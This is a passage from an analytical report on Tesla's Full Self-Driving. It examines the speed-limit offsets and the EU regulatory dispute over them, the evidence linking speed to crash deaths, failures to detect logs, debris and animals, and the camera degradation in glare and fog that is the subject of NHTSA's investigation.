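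David Solomon's 1964 study of American rural highways is the research most often cited for the premise. Solomon compared the speeds of some 10,000 drivers before their crashes with the normal speeds on the same roads, and found a U-shaped curve in which drivers near the average speed crashed least and slower and faster drivers crashed more. In 1985 the economist Charles Lave went further and argued from American state data that the spread of speeds predicted deaths better than the average speed did.

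Later research has weakened the evidence for the slow half of Solomon's curve. Solomon took the speeds before the crashes largely from drivers' and police officers' estimates, and he counted a car braking to turn into a driveway as a slow one. When later researchers left out turning vehicles, much of the extra risk at low speeds disappeared. In 1997, Craig Kloeden and colleagues avoided some of these problems by reconstructing crashes on Adelaide roads with a 60 km/h limit and measuring the speeds of other cars at the same places. They found that the risk of a crash causing injury roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above 60, with no clear increase below 60.

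Lave's result doesn't fully support Tesla's position either. A wide spread of speeds may well be dangerous, but slowing the fastest drivers narrows it as effectively as speeding up the slowest. The premise is most convincing for a car far below the general speed on a busy motorway, and weak for a car doing 50 in a city where others do 58.

The second premise, that the car can judge the flow of traffic, is easier to accept. Distance and speed are hard to estimate from a camera at 150 m, but most of the relevant vehicles are much closer and stay in view for several seconds. It is less clear which vehicles count as the flow. On a quiet road at night there may be only one other car, and if it is doing 140 km/h, measuring its speed correctly gives the software very little information about what speed is safe.

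Even if both premises are true, the conclusion only follows for collisions between vehicles moving in the same direction. Matching the speed of nearby cars does not protect a pedestrian whom the car hits. On a street with one lane each way, a car that keeps to 30 also holds most of the drivers behind it to 30. A car that follows the flow does not have this effect. If enough cars took their speed from one another, little would remain to bring traffic back towards the limit.

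Driving at the speed limit can annoy other drivers. Martins (2026), in *Tesla reduz velocidade do FSD/TAD na Europa*, invites Portuguese readers to try driving at the posted 30 or 40 km/h and see how soon others honk at them. Martins still concludes that if a limit is wrong for its road, the authorities should change the sign, and carmakers should not routinely ignore it. That seems right for badly chosen limits, but changing the sign doesn't help a car whose software has detected a limit of 50 km/h where the sign shows 100, which is the problem Tesla says the contextual function solves.

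### Tesla's evidence on matching traffic

Tesla supports the contextual function with Study 8, an analysis of 708 driving samples from its engineering cars in Europe. Tesla chose the samples at random from moments when the car was on a city street or a controlled-access road, such as a motorway, with at least one other vehicle ahead or behind going the same way. In each sample, the contextual function had raised the maximum above the detected limit, and the car was exceeding that limit.

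For each sample, Tesla compared the car's speed with the median and maximum speeds of the surrounding traffic. It excluded samples in which the car's speed or the median was below 25 km/h, which left 680. The car was at or below the median in 98% of these. In the other 12, it was slightly above the median but no faster than the fastest vehicle around it. Tesla calls the 680 samples "high-speed" cases, but with a cutoff of 25 km/h, they could include a car driving at 35 km/h in a 30 km/h zone.

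Twelve exceptions in 680 samples put the true rate between about 1% and 3%, allowing only for chance variation. The study is therefore decent evidence that the function works as Tesla designed it, and that FSD doesn't generally use a raised ceiling to drive faster than the traffic around it. However, the way Tesla chose the samples made this result likely. The function raises the ceiling when the traffic is faster, and Tesla looked only at moments when it had done so. A sample also needed to include only one other vehicle. If that vehicle is directly ahead, its speed is both the median and the maximum, and FSD cannot stay faster than it for long without hitting it or changing lanes.

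The study also can't show when the software detected the wrong limit, because Tesla compared the car's speed with the detected limit and with other cars' speeds, not with the sign. If the software detects a limit of 50 km/h on a street where the legal limit is 30, a Tesla doing 44 is 14 km/h over the legal limit but under the detected one, so it never enters the sample. If it speeds up to 52 to follow another car, it enters the sample as 2 km/h over the limit, when it is really 22 over. This method would have missed the speeding that Johanna.be recorded in Brussels with the contextual function switched off.

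Errors in the other direction distort the sample too. If the software detects 80 on a road where the limit is 100, a car doing 95 with the traffic counts as exceeding the limit, although its speed is legal. Tesla has this situation in mind when it concludes that the function "corrects for incorrect speed limit determination". Some of the 680 samples are presumably of this kind, but the published method doesn't separate them from cases where the detected limit was right and everyone was speeding, so the study can't show how often the function corrects a wrong limit.

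Speeding is common enough for that to matter. Imagine that the detected limit is too low on 5% of roads, that traffic runs well above it on all of those, and that traffic also runs well above a correct limit on 40% of the rest. When the car meets fast traffic, the probability that its limit is wrong is

P(limit wrong | fast traffic) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40) ≈ 0.12

With these hypothetical figures, the function would correct an error about one time in eight and contribute to speeding the other seven. It can only raise the speed ceiling, so it cannot help when the detected limit is too high, as on most of the Brussels streets.

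### What 10% does to the number of deaths

Study 8 contains no comparison of crashes at the limit with crashes above it. Researchers have studied that question for decades on ordinary roads, mostly by recording what happened when a country or a city changed its limits. The usual summary of their findings is the power model, which the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson developed. If the mean speed on a road changes from v₁ to v₂, the number of fatal crashes changes by a factor of about

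(v₂ / v₁)⁴

The exponent is lower for less serious crashes, at about two for crashes with any injury. The relationship is partly physical, because kinetic energy and braking distance both grow with the square of speed. A faster car is therefore more likely to hit something and more likely to kill someone when it does. The fourth power itself, however, comes from fitting data, not from a law of physics.

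A 10% rise in speed multiplies fatal crashes by 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46, an increase of about 46%. Rune Elvik reviewed the available studies in 2009 and found an exponent close to four for rural roads and motorways but only about 2.6 for urban streets, with a wide margin of error. With the urban exponent, the increase would be about 28%.

These percentages describe a road on which the average speed of all traffic has risen by 10%. They don't mean that a driver who sets a 10% offset is 46% more likely to kill someone. If one car in fifty goes 10% faster, the average speed rises by 0.2% and the model predicts about 0.8% more fatal crashes. The Adelaide study is a better guide to the individual driver's risk. In that study, the risk of an injury crash at 66 km/h in a 60 km/h zone was more than twice the risk at 60 km/h. Some of that increase may arise because people who drive fast also tend to take other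 risks, and software need not share those habits.

The same formula is unreliable for the old 50% ceiling, where it gives 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1, or about five times as many fatal crashes. The studies behind the model mostly observed changes of a few kilometres an hour, so a 50% rise lies far outside their data. The formula also gives the same factor for a rise from 30 to 45 km/h as for one from 100 to 150 km/h. Elvik later found that an exponential curve fitted the data better, which means that a given percentage increase does more harm on a fast road than on a slow one. A 50% rise would surely be much more dangerous than a 10% rise, but nobody has the data to quantify the danger reliably.

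All of this research concerns human drivers, as Tesla could fairly object. On the stopping distances worked out earlier, a computer that reacts a second sooner than a person needs less road to stop from 121 km/h than the person does from a legal 110. However, the computer would need even less road from 110, so its quicker reaction doesn't justify letting it speed. The comparison also assumes that the software recognises the obstacle as early as a person would. If it recognises the obstacle late or not at all, the extra speed makes the crash worse and leaves the supervising driver less time to prevent it.

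### Europe's dispute over the margin

Under UN Regulation 171, the international rules for driver-assistance systems of this kind, a system should work out the speed limit, display it and help the driver comply with it. Tesla therefore needs an exemption for the contextual function. It did not mention the speed offset in any of its five exemption requests, which suggests it thought the rules already allowed a driver to choose one.

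The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels non-profit that campaigns for safer roads, disagrees. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, published on 29 September 2026, it called on the European Commission and member states to reject both the offset and the contextual function. ETSC has also pointed out, in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, that the decision affects more than Tesla, because if the EU authorises FSD, the Commission must then propose amendments to Regulation 171 itself. Those amendments could extend Tesla's exemption to all carmakers.

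Governments disagree about how much to rely on the driver. The Dutch approval in April 2026 left the 50% offset available, and RDW stressed at the time that the driver "remains responsible and must always remain in control". An Estonian official similarly said that speeding remained a concern but that the country had approved FSD because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility, as Claims Journal (2026) reported from Reuters.

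Sweden has been the firmest opponent. Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Swedish Transport Administration, which runs the country's main roads, who expected Sweden to vote in favour only "if Tesla's speeding functionality is removed". The separate Swedish Transport Agency, which casts the vote, said in June that it was still assessing the matter. By November, Martins was describing Sweden's position as zero tolerance and listing Belgium and France among the countries worried about speeding, especially in towns.

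Germany wanted to reduce the margin by which the system could exceed speed limits, but not eliminate it. Schock (2026) reports in *Tesla-FSD* that the transport minister, Steffen Bilger, announced that Tesla had agreed in September to rename the system in the EU and to stop it from exceeding limits by more than 10%. As of early October, Schock had found no confirmation from Tesla.

The Dutch regulator, RDW, confirmed this a month later, when it announced that it had assessed and approved changes to the system, including the new name. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reported on 3 November that the changes lowered the largest permitted offset from 50% to 10%, and attributed this to the regulator. 凤凰网, a Chinese news site, gives the fullest account in *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). It reports that the offset now returns to zero every time the driver starts the car,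 and that the other speed functions are off by default. Tesla is sending the change over the air to cars with HW4, its fourth-generation driving computer.

Accounts differ on who proposed the cut. Martins writes that RDW considered the old margin excessive and demanded the cut, while Afonso writes that Tesla requested the changes and RDW approved them. Afonso's version fits better with Germany's announcement that Tesla had already agreed to the 10% figure in September. It also fits better with RDW's finding, reported by 凤凰网, that the changes had no negative effect on how the system works and that the original approval could remain unchanged. RDW would probably have put this differently if it had come to see the 50% margin as a danger.

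The reset may do as much good as the cap, because many people never change a default. A driver who once set 50% would have kept that setting on every later trip, including on school streets, but now has to choose to speed each time. The contextual function is harder to assess because the 10% cap applies to the offset, and 凤凰网 reports only that the remaining speed functions are off by default. If drivers can switch the contextual function back on, and if it may still follow traffic more than 10% above the limit, Tesla has addressed only one of the two ways of exceeding the limit that ETSC objects to.

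The new margin meets Germany's condition but not Sweden's. As of 5 December 2026, the EU's member states had not voted on the Dutch request. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* that their technical committee on motor vehicles had discussed the request at two earlier meetings, and that its next meeting was postponed from 1 to 7 December and then to 15 December. The draft agenda for that meeting is the first to mention a formal vote. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), from 1 December, still describes a vote on that date only as possible. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the EU's population. Ten had approved the system nationally by early November. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission has confirmed Tesla must make further safety-related changes before the system can be approved across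 the EU.

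## Animals and objects the system does not recognise

Keeping to the correct speed limit gives the software more time to recognise a deer standing in the lane, but the car can still hit the deer if the software never recognises it. In a missed detection of this kind, the camera image is good enough, but the object is hard to recognise. It may be rare, oddly shaped, low or small, or may move in a way that few training recordings contain.

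### Obstacles without a category

A conventional detector can report only the kinds of object that its developers listed in advance. For each patch of the image that might contain an object, it calculates a score for every category on the list. A log across the lane might score 0.08 as a traffic cone, 0.03 as a car and 0.02 as a pedestrian. If the threshold is 0.3, the software drops the patch and the planner receives data showing an empty lane. This can happen even if the network responded strongly to the log's outline, because it has no category in which to report the log.

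Training can make a detector worse at noticing objects outside its list. People draw labelled boxes around the cars, cyclists and other listed objects in the training images, and everything outside the boxes counts as background. If some of those images show a tyre on the road without a box, training lowers the detector's confidence scores for tyres. nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, labels 23 kinds of object, including animals and debris. Its standard detection test covers only ten kinds and leaves out both animals and debris, so missing them does not lower a detector's test score.

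Misclassifying an animal is less harmful than failing to detect it. If the detector classifies a deer as a horse, or even as a pedestrian, the planner can still brake for it, although it may predict that the deer will keep walking at a steady pace.

An end-to-end network can produce a braking command without a list of object categories, so in principle it can learn to slow for anything in the way. But it learns from recorded examples, and may not brake for things missing from them. Lu Guangquan of the Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, quoted in Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025), says that no training dataset contains such rare, dangerous situations. That is probably too strong for Tesla, which can search recordings from millions of cars. The release notes for FSD v14.3, reproduced by Cybertruck Owners Club, mention training on "harder examples" of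 small animals.

Occupancy networks are meant to avoid the problem by estimating which cells of the surrounding space are filled. A log, a sofa and a dead cow all become groups of filled cells, so the planner can steer around them without identifying them.

Occupancy prediction works best for large objects nearby. Occ3D, a 2023 public benchmark based partly on nuScenes recordings, uses cells 40 cm on a side and extends 40 m from the car. A log 30 cm high is shorter than one cell, and a car at motorway speed can't stop within 40 m. Tesla's cells may well be finer and reach further, but the network still has to learn from examples what a filled cell looks like at a distance, and it can easily confuse a low, distant object with the road surface. A filled cell also doesn't show whether the object matters, so software that brakes for everything that looks solid will brake for many harmless objects,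 such as plastic bags.

Other researchers teach the software what a normal road looks like and have it flag whatever differs. In 2016, Peter Pinggera and colleagues took this approach, comparing images from two cameras, and detected obstacles just 5 cm high at 20 m with few false alarms. That is a good result for obstacles lower than a kerb, but a car can stop within 20 m only if it is travelling at about 50 km/h or less.

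In 2021, Robin Chan and colleagues published SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark of images containing objects missing from standard training data. They scored methods by average precision, which rewards finding obstacles and penalises false alarms. On the road-obstacle images, flagging the pixels where an ordinary network had low confidence scored about 16%, and the best method they tested scored about 71%. When they tuned that method to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels, it also flagged about 3% of the harmless ones, a high rate for a car that processes 36 images a second. Later methods have scored much higher on the same images.

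### How small a log is at 74 metres

Even a detector with a category for logs needs enough pixels to work with. The height of an object in the image, in pixels, is

s = h·f / Z

where h is its real height, Z its distance and f the camera's focal length expressed in pixels, a measure of how much the lens and sensor magnify the scene. A car at 110 km/h needs about 74 m to stop once the software has recognised an obstacle. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a log 0.3 m high at that distance is

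0.3 × 2,000 / 74 ≈ 8 pixels

tall. If it lies across a 3 m lane, it is also about 80 pixels wide, so the network receives a thin dark stripe that looks much like a shadow, a wet patch or a seam of tar.

| Distance to the log | Height in the image | Height with half the resolution | Estimated distance if the software measures one pixel too few at full resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 4 pixels | 2 pixels | 200 m |
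| 74 m | 8 pixels | 4 pixels | 84 m |
| 33 m | 18 pixels | 9 pixels | 35 m |
| 20 m | 30 pixels | 15 pixels | 21 m |

A one-pixel error shifts the estimated distance by roughly Z²/(h·f), so the error in the estimate grows with the square of the distance. *DroneDAR* (2026) describes the same difficulty in estimating the distance of drones from a single camera: at long range, both size and appearance become poor guides, and the estimate depends heavily on how tightly the software crops the object.

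The table also assumes that the log's 0.3 m height is available to the software. Logs have no standard size, and a branch half as thick at half the distance makes a stripe of exactly the same height in the image. For vehicles, engineers can use features of known size to estimate distance. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) uses the lettering on number plates, and mentions an early camera-based cruise control that relied on the 3.7 m width of American lanes.

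The software can instead estimate distance from the point where the object meets the road, but this requires a precise value for the camera's angle. The number-plate paper cites a finding that a 2° tilt produces errors of more than 10% when the road is assumed to be flat. Much smaller tilts matter at long range. A camera 1.4 m above the road views a log 74 m away at a downward angle of only 1.1°, so an error of 0.1°, perhaps from a bump or a heavy load in the boot, changes the distance estimate by 6 to 8 m.

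Neural networks can also learn to estimate distance directly from the image, but they too have trouble with long distances. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which introduces a dataset with lidar measurements beyond 400 m, found that every method it tested underestimated long distances. It attributes this to training data dominated by nearby lidar measurements. The network with the best overall score was the least accurate at long range, while the one with the worst overall score was the most accurate there. A developer choosing by overall score would therefore have picked a poor network for motorways. Underestimating the distance to an obstacle does at least make a car brake early, provided it has recognised the obstacle.

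Simple systems reach their limit much sooner. *Vision-based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Obstacle Avoidance Scenarios* (2025) combined an off-the-shelf detector with a network that estimates depth from one camera, and found the depth estimates good enough for safe avoidance only within about 15 m. With the delay and dry-road braking assumed here, a car can stop within that distance from speeds up to about 43 km/h. Tesla has far more training data and computing power than this research project, so the 15 m figure is a poor guide to what FSD can do.

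At very long range, the main difficulty is detecting objects at all. *Telescope* (Ewen, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) resampled the image to help a detector find small, distant objects. Beyond 250 m, this raised mean average precision, the same kind of score averaged over categories, from 0.185 to 0.326, which is a large improvement but still a low score. *TruckDrive* (2026) found that existing methods struggled at long range and high speed even after training on its own long-range recordings. Lidar has a related weakness, since its resolution falls with the square of the distance, as Ewen and colleagues point out.

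### A log, a fallen tree and a steel ramp

On 21 August 2026, a Tesla owner posted a video of his car driving over a log lying across its lane. According to Electrek's *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping*, the car was travelling at 32 mph (51 km/h) with FSD on, on a wet, foggy rural road, and neither braked nor swerved. The owner confirmed that the car had HW3 hardware, the generation before HW4, and was running version 14.1 Lite of the software.

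HW3 dates from 2019 and has lower-resolution cameras and a less powerful computer than HW4. Williams reports in *Tesla's FSD Lite Seems To Have A Hard Time Seeing Trees* that the older cameras have 1.2 megapixels and the newer ones have 5. If both cover the same field of view, an object is about half as many pixels tall on the older camera. The HW3 computer has 8 GB of memory, compared with 16 GB per chip in HW4, and Electrek puts its memory bandwidth at roughly an eighth of HW4's. Tesla therefore compressed the HW4 network to make FSD Lite, which it began sending to HW3 cars in June 2026.

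Compressing a neural network may impair its recognition of logs on the road more than its recognition of cars. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues found that compressing image-recognition networks barely changed their average accuracy but made them noticeably less accurate on a small set of unusual images. If the same happened to FSD Lite, it would drive almost as well as the full version in ordinary traffic but have more trouble with rare obstacles. Tesla has not published a comparison of the two versions that would show whether this happens.

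Resolution alone probably doesn't explain why the system failed to recognise the log. On a wet road, a car doing 32 mph needs about 33 m to stop after its software recognises an obstacle. At that distance, a log 30 cm thick would be small but visible, about nine pixels tall and 90 wide even at half resolution.

The same day, another owner posted a night-time video of a car that did not slow for a fallen tree, so he had to brake himself. Williams reports that this car also ran v14.1 Lite, and that the owner tried the same spot three more times with the same result. This is better evidence than the log, because four failures in a row are unlikely to be a momentary lapse. The four attempts still don't show whether the car would have braked late if the driver had waited.

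Newer hardware has failed too. In September 2025, two Tesla enthusiasts set out to cross the United States using FSD in a nearly new Model Y with HW4. About 60 miles into the trip, the car hit a steel ramp lying on the motorway. *Tesla Fan Attempts Coast-To-Coast FSD Drive* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that FSD neither braked nor swerved at roughly 75 mph (121 km/h), and that the repair estimate exceeded $22,000. Most of the estimate was for the battery, which already had a fault and was replaced by Tesla under warranty. VICE's *Tesla Bros Attempted a Coast-to-Coast Trip in Self-Driving Mode* (2025) gives the software version as 13.9, probably a slip for 13.2.9.

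The ramp was in plain view, and Carscoops counted eight seconds of clear warning in the video. At that speed, a car covers about 270 m in eight seconds and needs only about 90 m to stop on a dry road. The people in the car didn't identify the ramp at once either. The passenger guessed that it was roadkill, and the driver seems to have waited for FSD to deal with it. Jalopnik describes a separate test by the car-review site Edmunds in which a 2026 Model Y on FSD also failed to avoid debris and the tester had to steer around it.

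### Missed, or treated as safe to drive over

The video of the log does not establish whether the software detected it. The network may have registered something on the road and treated it as passable. Drivers often run over twigs, flattened cardboard and strips of tyre, and a network trained on their driving should have learned to do the same. Fog may also have weakened the camera image, which would be a different failure.

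To tell a twig from a log, the software has to estimate height, and that estimate depends on distance. The image-size formula, rearranged, gives

h = s·Z / f

so an object that appears a third closer than it is also appears a third lower. A log 20 cm high would come out at 13 cm, just low enough to pass under a Model 3, which has about 14 cm of ground clearance. In this case the software would have detected the log, placed it roughly where it was, and still driven into it.

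Tesla's October 2025 release notes for the full FSD v14 list improved "offsetting" for tyres, branches and boxes (Electrek, 2025), which presumably means moving sideways to pass them. This does not help when a log blocks the whole lane and the car has to brake. A network that is fairly good at avoiding boxes could therefore still be bad at stopping for logs.

The fix depends on which explanation is right. If the network failed to detect the log, training it on more pictures of logs or using a better camera should help. If it detected the log but classed it as passable, Tesla would have to improve the network's height estimates or increase the training penalty for driving over solid objects. Engineers could replay the recording and check whether the network's internal map, if this version still produces one, shows occupied space where the log lay. Outside testers could lay beams of increasing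 height across a closed road. A car that drives over a 10 cm beam but stops for a 40 cm one is responding to height, whereas a car that ignores both has probably detected neither.

A log of that size is dangerous to drive over whether the software missed it or misjudged it. The owner admitted that he should have been watching the road, but said "the car definitely should have stopped".

### Why animals are harder than cars

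A 2008 Federal Highway Administration report to Congress estimated that American drivers hit one to two million large animals a year. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so these collisions are rare for any one driver, at one every 1.5 to 3 million miles. A developer can collect millions of images of cars in an afternoon, but may wait a long time for images of a deer on a motorway at dusk, and longer for images of a moose.

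Animals vary more in appearance than cars do. A car keeps its shape from one frame to the next, while a deer looks quite different with its head down, seen from the front or in mid-leap. Its brown coat blends into the verge, especially at night, when the headlights may light up only its legs or eyes. Its movements are also hard to predict, because it may freeze, turn back or follow another deer across the road.

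Some animals appear too late for any system to stop the car before it hits them. A deer running at 10 m/s crosses a 5 m verge in half a second, and a car at 110 km/h covers about 15 m in that time. If the deer leaves the trees when the car is 20 m away, even perfect recognition can reduce the impact speed only slightly, so the collision shouldn't count as a missed detection.

Kangaroos gave Volvo a different problem. Its animal detection, which used a camera and radar, came out of work with moose in Sweden. In 2017, David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, told the broadcaster ABC that hopping kangaroos confused the system because it used the ground as a reference for distance. A kangaroo in mid-air appeared further away, then closer when it landed. The geometry makes the error easy to calculate. Seen from a camera 1.4 m above the road, a kangaroo 40 m away with its feet half a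 metre off the ground appears to stand at

1.4 × 40 / (1.4 − 0.5) ≈ 62 m

and jumps back to 40 m on landing. Volvo was still developing its kangaroo detection at the time, so this is a record of an engineering problem and not of crashes.

In October 2024, a Tesla Model 3 running FSD hit a deer standing in its lane at night. The Drive reported that the car made no effort to avoid the animal, and suggested darkness or poor recognition of deer as possible reasons. The owner said the car didn't stop even after the impact, and found this surprising after "a dozen of false stops every day". A system that often brakes for no reason can still miss real obstacles. If it rates some deer as less likely to be obstacles than some shadows, no braking threshold can prevent both missed deer and false stops.

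Other makes did no better in the one large comparison that included an animal. In July 2025, the Chinese car outlet Dongchedi published tests of 36 cars on a closed motorway, at around 120 km/h according to Visor. In one test, a simulated wild boar darted across the road. Electrek reports that the only car to avoid it was a Tesla Model X, which relies on cameras alone, while a few others slowed enough for a minor collision. A Model 3, also camera-only, recognised the boar but slowed too late. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Crushes China’s ADAS Competition in New Crash Avoidance Tests* (2025) notes that many of Tesla's competitors had lidar. A Mercedes C-Class lost its radar sensor in the impact.

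The boar test is weak evidence for ranking the cars. Each car had only one attempt, and *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025) reports complaints that Dongchedi had not controlled the conditions well enough. The Model 3's late braking also shows that a collision doesn't prove a car failed to detect the obstacle. But the test does suggest that adding radar or lidar is not enough to solve the problem. Shao Mingfeng, a manager at the carmaker Voyah, which did not take part, said the tests had exposed a shared difficulty in recognising "non-standard obstacles".

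Thermal cameras are a more promising addition for animals, because a warm deer stands out against a cold verge in the dark. *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles via Thermal Sensing* (2025) used more than 12,000 thermal images of deer to train a detector, which found about 96% of the deer in test images. In difficult conditions its accuracy was 88–92%, compared with less than 60% for ordinary cameras. The thermal images all came from North Carolina, so the detector could perform worse elsewhere. A thermal camera would also be much less useful for detecting a log, which is usually about as warm as the road around it.

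### Deer that the car did brake for

FSD also stops for animals, sometimes in conditions where a person might not. *Cybertruck FSD Stops for 4 Deer on a Pitch-Dark Road*, by the Tesla accessory seller Basenor, describes a case from 29 March 2026 in which the driver did not have to intervene. Basenor's *FSD Supervised Avoids Deer in Direct Sunlight* covers a clip that Tesla published in July 2026. Teslarati reported an earlier case near Calgary in which a car on FSD braked at 110 km/h for a deer that the driver had not noticed. Basenor's *Tesla FSD v14.2.2.5 Dodges Highway Object at 70+ MPH* describes an April 2026 video in which FSD avoided debris.

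These videos show that cameras can detect deer at night, and the ramp video shows that HW4 cars do not always avoid large debris. The videos can't show how often either outcome happens, because owners post dramatic footage and Tesla promotes those in which the car avoids a collision. A video also may not show whether FSD or AEB braked, since AEB works while FSD is on and either could cause a hard stop at the last second.

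Comparing old failures with new successes is also risky because the software changes. Electrek reported that Tesla released v14.3 to HW4 cars in April 2026 with better handling of small animals and, by Tesla's own account, a 20% faster reaction time. If that applied to the whole half-second delay assumed here, it would save about 3 m at 110 km/h. The 2024 deer collision is therefore weak evidence of how a current HW4 car would behave. However, the Cybertruck stopped for the four deer before v14.3 came out, so the new version doesn't explain that success.

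A long drive without intervention can still leave a system's response to rare obstacles largely untested. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) reports that the owner David Moss travelled more than 2,700 miles from California to South Carolina in a Model 3 without intervening, as part of a run of over 12,000 miles. His trip went much better than the one that ended on a steel ramp after 60 miles, but he may not have met a ramp. If he met ten serious obstacles in 12,000 miles, a system that fails one time in four would still have about a 6% chance of handling them all. AMCI Testing, a research firm, drove more than 1,000 miles with FSD in 2024. Dnistran quotes its director, Guy Mangiamele, as saying that the system may handle a situation many times and then "inexplicably fail the next time".

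Owners have driven 10.5 billion km with FSD. Over that distance, human drivers would hit roughly 2,000 to 4,000 large animals at the American collision rate, although fewer if much of the driving was in cities. A handful of collision videos is consistent with FSD being far better than human drivers, but also with it being worse if most owners who hit a deer never post the footage.

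## Glare, fog and darkness, and the missing warning

Software can recognise a deer or a stopped lorry only if it is visible in the camera image. Low sun, fog, dust, darkness and dirt can hide it from a camera, as they can from a human eye. The car can still slow down and alert the driver, which may prevent a crash, but the software must first detect that the image has become unusable, and sometimes it fails to do so.

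A blinded camera can be fairly harmless if the system warns the driver promptly. Without a warning, the car keeps its speed, the steering feels normal and the screen may show an empty lane. On a dry road at 110 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 104 m to stop, so the warning has to come at least 3.4 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. If it comes only one second before, the car hits the obstacle before the driver has touched the brake. Drivers who can see the fog still can't tell whether FSD is working properly in it, and they may assume it is if it did last time.

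### What glare, fog and dirt do to an image

Each pixel in a camera sensor gathers light for a few milliseconds and outputs the amount as a number. Once a pixel is full, it outputs its maximum value, and the software cannot tell how much brighter the light was. This is called saturation, and a low sun easily causes it. But the sun's disc is only about half a degree across. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, as in the example of the log, it would be about 19 pixels wide, enough to cover a car 190 m away but not a nearer one.

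Stray light spoils much more of the image. Some sunlight bounces between the surfaces of the lens, or scatters off scratches and dust on the windscreen, and lands on pixels that should be dark. If L_b is the brightness of the road, L_o that of an object on it and L_s the stray light added to both, the contrast is

C = (L_b − L_o) / (L_b + L_s)

Stray light nine times as bright as the road therefore cuts the contrast of a dark car from, say, 30% to 3%.

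Fog droplets scatter some of the object's light out of the line of sight and scatter daylight into it, so a distant car takes on the brightness of the fog itself. Every metre of fog removes the same fraction of the remaining contrast, which gives

C = C₀ · exp(−βd)

where C₀ is the contrast at close range, d the distance and β a measure of how thick the fog is. Meteorologists usually define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left, which works out at about 3/β. With 100 m visibility, β is 0.03 per metre. A car at 110 km/h needs 74 m to stop on a dry road, and at that distance exp(−0.03 × 74) ≈ 0.11, so about 11% of the contrast is left.

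| Visibility | Contrast left at 74 m | Contrast left at 150 m |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 m | 11% | 1% |
| 200 m | 33% | 11% |
| 500 m | 64% | 41% |

Fog often comes with a wet road, on which the same car needs about 132 m to stop. At that distance, only 2% of the contrast is left when visibility is 100 m. The car would have to slow to 80 km/h to stop within 73 m. Better software can detect fainter objects, but only up to a point, beyond which the car has to slow down.

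Airborne dust weakens contrast in the same way but can appear much faster. A lorry that drops a wheel onto a gravel verge can raise enough dust to hide the road behind it within a second.

In the dark, the camera gets too little light. Photons arrive at random moments, so the count in a pixel that collects N of them on average fluctuates by about √N. With 10,000 photons, the fluctuation is 1% of the signal. With 25, it is 20%, enough to hide the difference between a brown deer and a dark verge in any single pixel. A network can pool neighbouring pixels, so a large animal nearby still stands out when a small or distant one doesn't. A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs the image, since a car at 110 km/h moves about 60 cm in 20 milliseconds.

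Dirt on the glass is too close to the camera to be in focus, so it shows up as a soft smear. It also scatters sunlight, so the image may be usable at noon but white at sunset. Wipers don't reach the inside of the glass, where vapours from plastics in the dashboard and camera housing can leave a film. In January 2026 Tesla sealed the front camera housing off from the cabin to deal with this.

### Nine crashes and the American investigation

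NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after learning of four crashes in which a Tesla on FSD entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), one crash killed a pedestrian and another caused an injury. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

NHTSA dates the fatal crash to 28 November 2023. Bloomberg later reported that the woman who died had left her car to help direct traffic around an earlier crash on an Arizona highway, and that the Tesla was heading into a low sun. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day.

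By the time NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, still with one death and one injury. Its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that were impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD again either did not detect the problem or warned the driver too late to react. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Losing track of a vehicle can be worse than braking late for it, because the software may speed up if it registers the lane as empty.

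Tesla told NHTSA that its update to the degradation detection may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. This is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented them, and it suggests that even Tesla expected no difference in the other six. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine crashes.

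In 2024 NHTSA was investigating whether FSD reacts appropriately to poor visibility. By March 2026 it had narrowed the suspected defect to a failure of the degradation detection to recognise the problem and warn the driver. This narrower allegation doesn't depend on FSD crashing more often than people do, which matters because nine crashes among millions of cars is a small number and people also drive into things in fog. Software changes such as earlier warnings could also fix the defect without new sensors.

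NHTSA opened the engineering analysis that followed, EA26002, on the same day. It widened the scope to 3,203,754 vehicles, including those of the 2026 model year, and added six recent incidents for study. The investigation now extends to the degradation detection "both as originally deployed and later updated". TTNews noted that the upgrade to an engineering analysis could give NHTSA the basis to seek a recall.

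On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. In the covering letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to avert the hazard themselves. NHTSA limits the inquiry to conditions that the car cannot clear by itself, which mostly excludes ordinary rain and darkness because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

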